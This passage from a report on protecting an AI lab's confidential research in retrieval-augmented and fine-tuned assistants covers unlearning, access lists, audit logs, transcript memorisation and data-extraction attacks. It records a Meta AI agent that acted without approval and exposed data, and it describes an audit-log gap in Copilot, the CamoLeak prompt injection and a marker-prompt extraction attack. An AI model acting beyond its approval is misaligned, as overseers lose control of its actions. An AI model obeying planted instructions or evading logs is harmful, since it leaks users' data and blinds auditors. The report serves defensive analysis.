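More reliable unlearning takes nearly as much computation as retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model until its outputs matched those of one that had never seen the forgotten material. The trained model still relearned the material much faster, so matching outputs did not prove that the knowledge had been removed. They then trained a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs. It behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly. A variant that needs less computation adds noise to the old weights instead of using a fresh model. At its strongest setting, it was as robust as full retraining and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

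The models in those experiments had about 100 million parameters and had to forget Korean or multiplication. If the proportions hold for larger models, unlearning makes sense mainly for secrets that entered a model during its original training, where saving 20 to 40% is worth a lot of money. A lab that has fine-tuned on a known set of documents and kept the earlier version is better off fine-tuning that version again.

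### Splitting and merging compartments

Suppose the lab splits the recipe, so that five of the nine remaining researchers may see only the data mix and the other four only the training settings. An administrator has to write new ACLs for the sixty chunks in the document store. This takes some judgement, because a chunk that discusses both subjects has to go to one group, or somebody has to rewrite it as two. None of the nine may now see summaries that draw on both halves, so the software has to find those summaries by their sources and regenerate them. If the lab keeps a separate index for each group, it also has to build two new ones.

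A model fine-tuned on the whole recipe can't be divided in this way. None of the nine may read all of the model's training data, so under Bhatt and colleagues' rule the lab has to retire it and train two new models. If the lab keeps the old model running until the new ones are ready, all nine can still use it to draw on both halves.

Merging two compartments is less urgent because it only adds permissions. In the store, each document's ACL gets more names, and the assistant can combine the two sets of documents at the next search. Old summaries may keep access lists that are too short, which makes the assistant less useful but leaks nothing. Each group can start using the other's fine-tuned model straight away, but the lab must train a third model to combine knowledge from both compartments. The main risk is that documents that were harmless apart may reveal something together, so the lab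 should look for such combinations before it changes the ACLs.

### Audit trails

When someone leaves or a secret turns up at a competitor, the lab needs to know who received what. Retrieval software can log the user, time, question and chunk ID every time it puts a chunk in the model's context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests storing a version number and indexing date with each chunk, so the lab can tell which version the model received. On Monday the lab could list every part of the recipe that the assistant fetched for the departing researcher. If the assistant never fetched the note on failed runs for her, she is less likely to have seen it, though she may have opened the file directly.

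A retrieval log records which passages entered the context, not which ones shaped the answer. If the assistant fetched ten chunks and gave one sentence of advice, the log lists all ten. Some methods try to identify the passages that influenced the answer. Xu and colleagues describe RAG-Forensics, which traces a harmful output back to the passages responsible, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches cryptographic evidence of the sources to each answer. Most of this work aims to find planted falsehoods, but a lab could also use it to investigate leaks.

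A log is only useful if it is complete. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarize a file without leaving a record in the audit log. Normally the log noted that Copilot had opened the file for the user, but if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file, the log was empty. Korman wrote in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he had found the fault while testing something else, so other people could have triggered it by chance.

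Korman says Microsoft rated the fault "important", told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and said it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant*, a news report, adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, about a year before the fix. The OECD lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). Most of the detail comes from Korman, but he published his requests and the resulting log entries.

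The fault could have hidden activity a lab wants to see, such as an employee collecting documents in the week before she leaves, though it didn't give users access to files they weren't allowed to open. A request about the form of the answer changed the log, so the log entry apparently depended on what the assistant did after it had read the file. The search software should write the log entry itself, before it passes any text to the model, so that no prompt can affect the entry.

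Other gaps in the search log are easy to create. If the assistant answers from a cache or a saved memory, it runs no search, so nothing is logged. An agent that uses its own account may be logged under its own name instead of the user's. The log also needs protection, because questions about the recipe can reveal the recipe's contents. If a lab lets all its engineers read the logs for debugging, they can use them to get around the ACL.

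### Tracing an answer to training data

A lab can also log every question and answer from a fine-tuned model, but the log won't include sources because the model doesn't open any documents to answer. If the lab uses a separate adapter for each compartment, the log can show that the adapter trained on the recipe was active, but not whether the answer used the recipe, another document in that compartment or general knowledge.

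Researchers can estimate the connection. An influence function asks how much the model's loss on an answer would change if a given training document had counted slightly more or less. The usual formula is

influence ≈ −*g*<sub>answer</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>document</sub>,

where each *g* is a gradient, the list of weight changes that would most quickly raise the loss on that text, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. No computer can store that, so practical methods replace H with an approximation. Bourtoule and colleagues also doubted that influence functions could be adapted to measure how a single document changes the weights of a complex model.

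Repetition makes the estimates harder to interpret. If the recipe's learning rate is in a dozen run logs, removing any one of them would barely change the answer, so each log gets a low score even though the model learned the number from them collectively. The lab could check this by retraining the model without any of the twelve and asking again. But training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can give different answers, and the lab would need several runs with the logs and several without to be confident.

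When a lab investigates a leak, a fine-tuned model's recorded answers are much weaker evidence than a retrieval log. Suppose a competitor publishes the unusual learning-rate schedule from one of the lab's training recipes. If the recipe was in a document store with a complete log, the lab can list the people whose sessions received the chunk containing the schedule. With a fine-tuned model, the lab can search the recorded answers for the schedule, but it may miss an answer that gave the idea away in other words. It also can't be sure whether an answer with the right numbers came from the recipe or was a good guess.

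## How retrieved secrets enter weights through training on transcripts

Labs improve their assistants by training on records of past sessions, which include what the assistant retrieved. A secret that a lab keeps in a document store can therefore still end up in the model's weights.

### From a search result to a training example

Suppose one of the ten researchers asks why a larger run keeps failing. The search software finds her name on the recipe's ACL and puts three chunks into the context. The assistant answers that the recipe's peak learning rate of 0.0003 is too high for a model of this size and suggests 0.0002. Other software then saves the session as a transcript. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* describes a coding agent's transcript as the full log of the interaction, which can include the agent reading files and running tests. The saved transcript therefore contains the recipe's text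 as well as the answer.

A few weeks later, another team prepares training data for the next version of the assistant. The team might select sessions where the researcher accepted the answer and fine-tune the model to answer the same way. Or it might use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In both cases, the weights change to fit answers that depended on the recipe. The lab then gives the new model to all of the assistant's few hundred users.

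The search filter correctly applied the document's ACL, but the transcript is a new file, and whoever runs the logging system sets its permissions. Meta had trouble at this stage with its Model Capability Initiative, which recorded US employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements for AI training. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Meta was pausing the program because sensitive data from it had become accessible to the entire workforce. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* lists private conversations and performance data among the exposed material, and TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* adds full prompts. All three reports describe exposure of the collected data, before any leak from a trained model was at issue.

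### Training a model to do without the document

Context distillation deliberately moves a document into a model's weights. It trains a student model, which is not given the document, to answer like a teacher model that is. One version is the self-distillation method of Kujanpää and colleagues, described earlier, which brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to the accuracy of retrieval on questions about single documents.

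Kujanpää and colleagues relate the expected gap between teacher and student to the mutual information

I(*c*; *a*<sub>i</sub> | *q*, *a*<sub>1…i−1</sub>),

which measures how much the document *c* helps to predict the next token *a*<sub>i</sub>, given the question *q* and the answer so far. The student closes the gap by learning whatever the document contributes to the answers, so a useful answer about the recipe teaches it a lot.

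In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the document consisted of lessons that a model had written down from its own attempts at problems. The researchers put the lessons into the teacher's context, had the student answer new problems without them, and trained the student towards the probabilities that the teacher gave to each token of the student's answers. The table shows accuracy for the lessons that had worked best on separate test problems.

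| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | After training, no lessons in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |
| Frozen Lake, a navigation game | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |

Each game had only 128 test problems, so the trained model's lead over lessons in context in Sokoban is just seven wins. But the jump from 9.4% is far too big to be chance, and training took only 50 steps of 128 answers each. A lab could use the same method to train skills from the ten researchers' sessions into the shared assistant, making them available to everyone who uses it.

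The transfer isn't always complete. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested distilled models with the original context put back, and on some tasks they still did better with it. On other tasks the context made them worse, and they got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. If a lab distils its recipe into the assistant, retrieving the recipe might therefore no longer help.

### Transfer by accident

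In ordinary training on transcripts, unlike in context distillation, the retrieved text usually stays in the input, ahead of the answer. When the model has to predict "0.0003" and the number is already in its context, it can copy the number instead of memorizing it.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how much this matters in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by subject, and added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others it had "[redacted]" in the code's place. As is usual in such fine-tuning, the loss covered only the answer.

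Afterwards they hid every code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. They converted the right code's rank *r* into a score called exposure,

log<sub>2</sub>(10,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(*r*),

which is 13.29 if the right code ranks first and about 1 if it ranks in the middle. When the input had contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions, which is close to guessing. When the input had been redacted, it reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 repetitions. A model that reads screenshots showed an even bigger difference. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 repetitions with the code visible, and it reached the maximum after four with the code masked.

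The models trained with visible codes had learned to copy them. When the researchers put a different code into the input, GPT-OSS-20B returned the new one every time. This copying helps protect a lab that trains on complete transcripts, but the protection disappears if the training software removes the retrieved text and keeps the answer. That could easily happen in a long session if, for instance, the software drops old search results to save space. Training on every token of the transcript, including the search results, would also remove the protection, because it amounts to fine-tuning on the recipe itself.

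When a research assistant works out new settings from the recipe's numbers, it does more than copy them. This is more like another test, in which the input gave the code in binary and the model had to convert it. Exposure in that test was between the two extremes at first and came close to the maximum with more repetitions.

Some retrieved text never appears in the answer. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. People's names were in the summaries but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before training, though both totals covered only 15 different names. Llama 3.1 8B completed 48, down from 83.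 So text that appears only in the input can leave a trace, but the effect is small and inconsistent, at least for names.

No published study seems to have trained a model on a lab's real transcripts and then measured what it revealed about the retrieved documents. The controlled tests also use codes and names, which have no use outside their own record. But if a hundred sessions contain a document that recommends halving the share of web text late in training, and a good answer in each session follows that advice, the model might learn to give the advice without the document. A model can produce a four-digit code just by copying it from the document, while good advice also fits many situations where the document is absent. Nobody has tested whether leaving the document in the input protects an idea as well as it protects a code.

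### Recovering data from later training

Post-training follows a model's original training on general text. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, so transcripts would normally enter at this stage. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a lot of post-training data can be extracted from the trained model.

Their attack is simple. Chat models learn in post-training that a special marker opens the user's turn. The researchers gave a model little more than that marker, and it wrote a user's question and then answered it. They collected a million such texts from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, and used embeddings to find the closest match to each among its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Many were near-copies. One repeated a mathematics problem's question and explanation but changed the wrong answer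 options. The researchers estimate that comparing the texts letter by letter undercounts memorization at least tenfold, because it misses most such cases.

They then trained a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 78.5% on school mathematics, against 73.8% for a model trained on the original data. It did worse on harder mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). A competitor with the model's weights could therefore recover much of the fine-tuning data's value without stealing the data.

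The attack also worked on reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although that kind of training rewards good answers, not repeating the questions. The probability of the model generating some questions had risen from about 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the researchers could not explain how. A lab's questions can be as sensitive as the answers. For example, "Why did the run diverge after we went to 60% web text?" reveals an experiment and its result.

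Earlier work was more reassuring. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a low risk that a model memorizes the data used to train its reward model, the separate model that scores its answers. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites little evidence that models memorize reinforcement learning data, but it also cites a finding that text memorized during fine-tuning mostly survives later reinforcement learning. The risk from fine-tuning on transcripts is therefore better documented than the risk from reinforcement learning on them.

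Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's standard as a nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence. Cooper was criticizing a different paper, which counted runs of five words, but the warning about coincidence also applies to similarity scores, since two ordinary exam problems can resemble each other. The standard suits a court case about a copied book but is too strict for judging harm to a lab, because a learning rate is only a few tokens long.

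The attacker must control the marker, which the company normally inserts. A colleague typing questions into the assistant can't control it, but someone who steals the weights can.

### How often one recipe would appear

If the assistant's users produce 20,000 transcripts a week and 0.5% of them quote the recipe, that makes 100 transcripts, or two per working day from each of the ten researchers. In Noor and colleagues' tests, two of the four small models output most of the planted items at ten copies, and a third model did at fifty.

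The same hundred transcripts could be nearly harmless or cause a serious leak, depending on whether the training software leaves the retrieved text in the input. A hundred copies looks well above the dangerous number in Noor and colleagues' results, but their training examples left the private item out of the input, so the model had to memorize it. The recipe's transcripts normally keep it in. Schwarzschild and colleagues' 64 repetitions, with the item visible in the input, had almost no effect, although they made up 0.64% of the training data, slightly more than the recipe's 0.5%.

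The count also depends on how many sessions the lab keeps and which parts of the recipe they quote. Over 13 weeks, the ten researchers would produce 1,300 such transcripts. If the training team keeps the best tenth, 130 remain. If each quotes two of the recipe's sixty chunks, and all chunks are equally popular, each chunk appears about four times, or 13 times over three passes through the data. But researchers rely on some settings more than others, and the model sees those more often. A chunk with the peak learning rate might appear in half of the 130 transcripts, or 65 times per pass.

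A lab can't prevent memorization by setting a safe number of copies of a secret in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.36 in one set of runs, but 13.29 when the training data also contained other codes with more repetitions. Exposure also depended on when a code appeared in training. With a constant learning rate, late codes were much more exposed than early ones, but with a learning rate that fell over time, late codes were the least exposed. In Szep and colleagues' hospital data, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it.

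### What companies say about training on sessions

AI companies generally promise business customers that they won't train on their sessions. Anthropic says this about chats and coding sessions under its commercial plans. It may train on sessions from consumer accounts if the user allows it. Since September 2025, it has treated users as allowing this unless they switch the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

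GitHub makes a similar distinction for Copilot, its coding assistant. According to *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub trains on sessions from individual plans unless the user opts out, but not on sessions from business plans. It also says that it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", a phrase it chose deliberately because code that Copilot processes from a private repository during a session may be used for training unless the user opts out.

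Companies make much weaker promises about training on their own staff's sessions, which are a valuable source of data. GitHub says that it started training on Microsoft employees' sessions over the past year, that users in several languages accepted more of Copilot's suggestions as a result, and that it will train on its own employees' sessions next. The Information, in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, reports that Microsoft's leaders see the code of the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers as an advantage over rivals.

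Anthropic has disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that Claude 4's training data includes "data we generated internally at Anthropic", which could cover anything from purpose-written exercises to researchers' everyday sessions. The report scored Anthropic zero on disclosure of which usage data it trains on. None of these statements explains what a lab does with sessions in which its researchers discussed unpublished methods. A business that buys an assistant has a contract to keep its sessions out of training, but when a lab uses its own assistant, only its internal rules determine whether it trains on those sessions.

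According to an internal memo seen by The Information, Meta told teams to pause some tasks involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools because the tools' output could accidentally end up in Meta's training data. Meta was worried about its partners' reaction rather than its own secrets. To keep either such output or its own secrets out of training data, a company has to know where each training example came from.

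### Keeping the recipe out of the next model

The most direct remedy is to exclude every session that retrieved a restricted document, which is easy with a complete retrieval log. Excluding the recipe's 100 transcripts removes only 0.5% of a week's data, but a lab with forty compartments of similar size would lose 20%. Those sessions are probably the best ones, because in them experienced researchers work on the lab's hardest problems, and GitHub's results suggest that professionals' sessions are worth having. Exclusion also misses secrets that a researcher typed from memory, since no search ran.

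Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Pausing can keep out secrets that a log misses, but only if people remember to do it, and an agent may work on the recipe for hours.

Labels are more precise than exclusion. The software gives each transcript the names of the people who may read every document in it:

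readers(transcript) = readers(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ readers(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∩ … ∩ readers(*d*<sub>n</sub>).

In the earlier example with six documents, only researcher B may read both documents 3 and 5, so the transcript of a session in which the assistant read both has only researcher B on its access list. A training set's list contains only the people who are on every transcript's list, and those people may use the resulting model. This applies Bhatt and colleagues' rule to transcripts instead of documents. If the lab trains on every transcript, the list is soon empty. In practice, the team would first decide who the model is for and then train only on transcripts that all of those people may read.

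Labels exclude more transcripts from training when the assistant searches widely. An agent may open twenty documents and use only two, but one restricted document among the other eighteen is enough to keep the transcript out of the shared model's training data. The team could recover some of these sessions by having the assistant redo the task with access only to open documents, provided the question itself reveals nothing restricted. Every later processing step also has to preserve the labels. If someone turns transcripts into practice exercises with a tool that drops the labels, the exercises look as if anyone may train on them.

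Redaction keeps the session and removes the secret, but like an output filter, it can miss the secret because "0.0003" looks like any other number. Partial redaction can be worse than none, because blanking out the recipe in the retrieved text but missing the number in the answer creates the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues' models memorized fastest. The filter has to remove the secret from both places or neither. Replacing the number with the same invented value in both would still let the model practice copying from retrieved text, but the assistant's reasoning about why 0.0003 was too high might no longer make sense.

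A lab could also use gradient clipping, which caps how much each example can change the weights. In Noor and colleagues' tests, clipping reduced accuracy little or not at all. It delayed memorization in some models but didn't prevent it. With clipping, they recovered almost nothing from Llama 3.2 1B at ten copies but every item at fifty. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised recovery at fifty copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. Clipping therefore wouldn't protect a secret copied a hundred times a week. Adding noise as well stopped the extraction in their tests but, as described earlier, made the models much less accurate.

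Finally, the lab can train on the ten researchers' sessions and give the resulting model or adapter only to them. The ten lose nothing, but everyone else's assistant doesn't learn from their work, and the compartment has only its own data to train on, about 5,200 transcripts a year at 100 a week. Ye and colleagues' method eases this shortage because the model generates its own practice answers (6,400 in their experiments), so it mainly needs good problems and lessons.

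The compartment's model can then leak secrets too. It can answer questions about the recipe without retrieving anything, so the retrieval log for its sessions shows no restricted documents. If the training team checks only that log, the sessions will look safe to train on. Because the input doesn't contain the recipe, the next shared model has to memorize what the answers reveal. Each transcript therefore needs the label of the model that generated it as well as the labels of any documents retrieved.

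## What deployed systems show

According to published accounts, OpenAI keeps its internal knowledge outside the model and checks each user's permissions, Microsoft sells a way to fine-tune models on company documents, and Google has trained a model on its own code. The companies report a lot about how useful these systems are but very little about leaks.

### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal agent that lets OpenAI's employees ask questions about company data in plain English. The company's data platform holds 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 internal users in engineering, product and research. The agent finds the right tables, writes and runs a database query, and tries again if the result looks wrong. It can also search Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages. When someone asked why use of a feature had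 dipped in December, the agent found that a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November.

The software embeds these documents and stores them with their permissions, and a retrieval service checks access when somebody asks a question. Emma Tang, whose team built the agent, told VentureBeat that it always uses the employee's personal token, so it can open only the tables that the employee can open. If the employee lacks access to a table, the agent says so or uses another dataset that they can read. This avoids the confused deputy problem described earlier.

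The agent answers only in private channels or the user's own interface, so colleagues with fewer permissions don't see its replies. It can write only to a test area that OpenAI wipes periodically. Tang calls such controls "dumb guardrails" and wants more of them. Like a query-time filter, they don't depend on the model's judgement.

Tang also said that her team uses GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning it. OpenAI could fine-tune a model more easily than almost any other company, yet it supplies all of this knowledge through the context. This is only weak evidence against fine-tuning, because two engineers built the agent in three months and much of the knowledge it needs changes daily, which favours retrieval anyway.

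The agent is mainly an analytics tool. Its developers test it by comparing its queries and results with handwritten queries and their results, which doesn't show whether it could help a researcher plan a training run. OpenAI's Slack and Notion presumably contain research discussions, but Xu, Suresh and Tang give no examples of using the agent to find research know-how. They also report no tests of whether it leaks restricted information.

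### A memory that everyone shares

When a user corrects the agent, or the agent discovers something useful, it offers to save the lesson. Users can save lessons for themselves or in a global memory, and can edit them later. In one case, the agent couldn't pick out an experiment's data until it learned the exact text string that identified the experiment. In another, it was still working on a question after more than 22 minutes without its memory, but took 82 seconds with it.

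A global memory could easily expose restricted knowledge. Suppose one of the ten researchers cleared for the recipe tells the agent that all the successful runs have "half-web-late" in their names. If she saves this globally, the agent may repeat it to an uncleared colleague who asks about data mixes. The colleague can't open the tables, but the name reveals that the lab halves the share of web text late in training.

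The only safeguard Xu, Suresh and Tang describe is that the agent asks the user before saving anything. The user has to notice when a useful tip is also confidential, probably while thinking about something else. OpenAI may have other controls that the blog post doesn't mention.

A stricter system would apply the rule for labelling transcripts to memories too, and so permit a global memory only if everyone is allowed to read every document and table the agent opened in the session. This would also block many harmless lessons, such as a reminder that a restricted table counts some users twice. Someone from the compartment could approve those by hand.

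Descriptions of tables need similar care. Every day, OpenAI's software combines past queries, experts' notes and summaries that its coding agent, Codex, writes after reading the code behind each table. A summary of a restricted table can reveal what an unpublished experiment measures, even to someone who can't see the results. Tang told VentureBeat that her team prepared context and memory department by department, but that "at some point it's all in the same database." She considers this an advantage because a senior leader can combine sales, engineering and product data in one query. But in a lab with compartments, every summary needs the same ACL as its table.

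### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning applies Bhatt and colleagues' rule about who may use a fine-tuned model. In *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*, Chandra (2025) says that assistants using a general model and retrieval may not understand a company's processes, terminology and style. Two early customers, the consultancy Ernst & Young and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, praised the service but gave no measurements. A preview for organizations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences was due to start in April 2026, according to a Microsoft customer notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

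According to Microsoft's instructions for an early version, the person making the model picks files in SharePoint (Microsoft's document system) and the security groups that will use the model. The software applies the rule by leaving out every file those groups can't read, and it suggests other groups that would let it include more. It would train on the recipe if a lab picked a group of just the ten researchers, but not if the lab picked a whole department. Experts then review generated training examples, and training takes up to a day.

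The protection is weaker after training. The software trains on a copy of the files that keeps the ACLs from the day of training, but the agent's owner can change who may use it at any time. Chandra writes that the service automatically checks that the people who can use a model can also read its data. Microsoft's guide for administrators doesn't say whether the software repeats this check when the owner adds a user or when somebody loses access to an original file. Without another check, the owner could share a model trained on the recipe with the whole department.

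The customer's rules on data loss and retention don't apply to the training copy either. Microsoft keeps the copy while the agent is active, for up to two years, so a document that a lab deletes from SharePoint stays in the copy. Deleting the agent removes the copy and the model. The customer has to retrain the model to remove one person's data after a valid request under privacy law.

An administrator who needs to stop a tuned model quickly should block or delete the agent itself. Turning off Copilot Tuning for the whole organization may not be enough. One passage in Microsoft's guide says this prevents the use of tuned agents, but others say existing agents keep working.

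Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning overview* recommends retrieval for broad tasks and for information that changes daily, and fine-tuning for well-defined, repetitive tasks that depend on static content or a particular style. By that advice, a lab might fine-tune a model to write run reports in its usual format, but should keep the results in a document store.

### Models trained on company code

Google has trained a model on far more internal material than a Copilot Tuning customer would use. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens from the company's software work. These include code, reviewers' comments with the edits that resolved them, failed builds with their fixes, and design documents. In the paper's illustrative data mix, documentation and internal questions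 and answers make up only 5%. Most of the rest shows engineers writing, changing and repairing code, so the model learns know-how more than facts from it.

Kini and colleagues argue for training because general models have never seen Google's internal libraries and retrieval gives mixed results that depend on search quality. They also consider LoRA adapters too small to absorb a trillion tokens.

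They first continued training the finished Gemini model, which then lost much of its general ability. They got better results by starting from a checkpoint saved before Gemini's original training ended and mixing in some of the original data. The table shows scores on three kinds of general programming task.

| Model | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
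| Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Internal data added after original training | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Internal data added earlier, with original data | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

An AI lab can copy this method because it has its own checkpoints and training data, but a company that buys access to a finished model usually can't.

In September 2025, Google randomly gave 29,000 developers either ordinary Gemini or Gemini for Google, which is trained on internal knowledge, for seven working days without telling them which. Developers with the specialized model needed 23% fewer iterations to get what they wanted and accepted 4.5% more of the suggested blocks of code. The code they accepted was 17% more likely to remain in the final version. No other published test shows the benefit of training on internal knowledge in real work at a similar scale.

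The test wasn't perfectly blind, because some developers with ordinary Gemini noticed that it seemed worse and looked for ways to get the specialized model back. People who think they have the worse tool may accept less of its code, which could exaggerate the difference. On Google's two internal benchmarks, the specialized model scored only 4 to 5% higher.

A bigger limitation is that Kini and colleagues didn't compare training with retrieval. Both models worked inside the same coding agent, which could edit several files and correct itself from test results, so the gains from training were in addition to any benefit from what the agent could already read. But ordinary Gemini struggled especially with Google's rules for building and importing code. MemCoder stores rules of this kind as short guidelines and retrieves them later, so better retrieval might have achieved part of the gain.

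Some smaller studies compare retrieval with fine-tuning directly. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) tested code completion on two large private repositories and found that fine-tuning beat retrieval even when both used the same information. The software company C3 AI tested models on code for its own platform. Frontier models with a single search of the documentation passed 11% of the tests, no measurable improvement over having no search. Agents with specialized tools passed about 60% but took around two minutes per question. C3 AI's fine-tuned model did best and answered in under a second. The company has an interest in this result, but the gap between agents and a single search fits the earlier evidence that agents get much more out of documentation.

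However, a better general model can be more useful than one that has learned a company's own libraries by training on its internal code. Some Google engineers prefer Anthropic's Claude Code, which has presumably never trained on Google's private code, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026).

Google won't release its internal coding models because they contain trade secrets, according to heise online, which cites a report by The Information. Keeping the models internal protects the secrets from outsiders but doesn't distinguish among Google's developers. Kini and colleagues don't describe separate permissions for different developers, or any test of what the model reveals.

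Some of the model's later training data also comes from logs of employees' conversations with internal chatbots. Google anonymizes the logs and has experts review them for quality, but a secret in an answer would remain in the logs unless a reviewer recognized it.

Nvidia has fine-tuned models on its chip designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that the training data covered the design code and specifications of every GPU the company had ever made. Junior designers can ask the model how a part works instead of interrupting a senior engineer. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, matched or beat a general model five times their size in 2023. Current general models are so much better at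 using documents that this result is weak evidence about whether Nvidia would still need to fine-tune.

No frontier lab seems to have stated publicly that it trains research assistants on its own unpublished AI research. Google comes closest. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the company's internal AI tools were "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that co-founder Sergey Brin required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex tasks. Google also trains some internal models on private code, but none of this shows that an assistant has been trained on unpublished training recipes. The lack of a statement is only weak evidence that no lab does this, because a lab would gain little by announcing it.

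### How permissioned retrieval has failed

The most common failure is accidental oversharing, which needs no attacker. Microsoft's Copilot can find anything its user may open, so a file shared too widely can turn up in answers. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* therefore recommends reviewing existing sharing as part of introducing the assistant. If somebody stored the recipe in a folder open to all staff three years ago, hardly anyone would have come across it by browsing, but an assistant can find it the first time a colleague asks about learning rates. The fix is to correct the ACL. Changing the model wouldn't help, because the software is following the permissions it has.

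CamoLeak was a prompt injection attack that worked even though the ACLs were correct. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that text planted by an outsider could make GitHub Copilot Chat leak a user's private code and the description of an unfixed security flaw. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that Copilot had the same permissions as the person using it. Copilot needed those permissions to answer the user's questions, and the attack exploited them. This is the same weakness as in Bhatt and colleagues' meeting-date example, but in a product that people were using.

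By 14 August, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off images in Copilot Chat, which closed the route the data had leaked through. The model could still follow planted instructions, so any other route to the outside would need its own fix. This supports cutting off a lab assistant's access to outside services while a secret is in its context.

Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot used such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft blamed an error in its code, and neither a wrong ACL nor an attack was involved. By 20 February, according to TechInformed, Microsoft had corrected the cause and its fix had reached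 most of the affected customers. Public notices didn't disclose how many customers were affected.

Those folders normally belong to the person using Copilot, so in most cases she could probably read the emails already. The policy was meant to keep certain text from the model rather than from her, and it failed to do that. A lab that uses such a policy for its most sensitive compartments should test it in every folder and file type, because a filter that works in the inbox can fail in Drafts.

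In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta helped cause the kind of permission error that other assistants then inherit. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that an engineer followed faulty guidance from the agent and made a large volume of company and user data visible to employees who shouldn't have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta treated it as a severe incident. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) adds that the agent had acted without approval.

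The immediate remedy was to end the exposure. A query-time filter doesn't protect restricted data while the permissions are wrong, so a lab could guard against a repeat by requiring a second person to approve any change that opens such data to a large group, whether an agent or an engineer proposes it.

### Why leaks from weights are harder to see

These four cases all concern permissions, filters or planted text, and none involves a fine-tuned model revealing a restricted document to a colleague. That does not establish that fine-tuned models leak less.

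Leaks through retrieval are easier to recognize because the answer often names or quotes a file, so a user can see that she has received something she shouldn't have. Administrators can also search Copilot's activity history, which includes prompts, answers and citations, though the audit fault described earlier showed that such records can be incomplete.

An answer from trained weights comes without a source, so a colleague who gets advice based on the recipe may take it for general knowledge and has no reason to report it.

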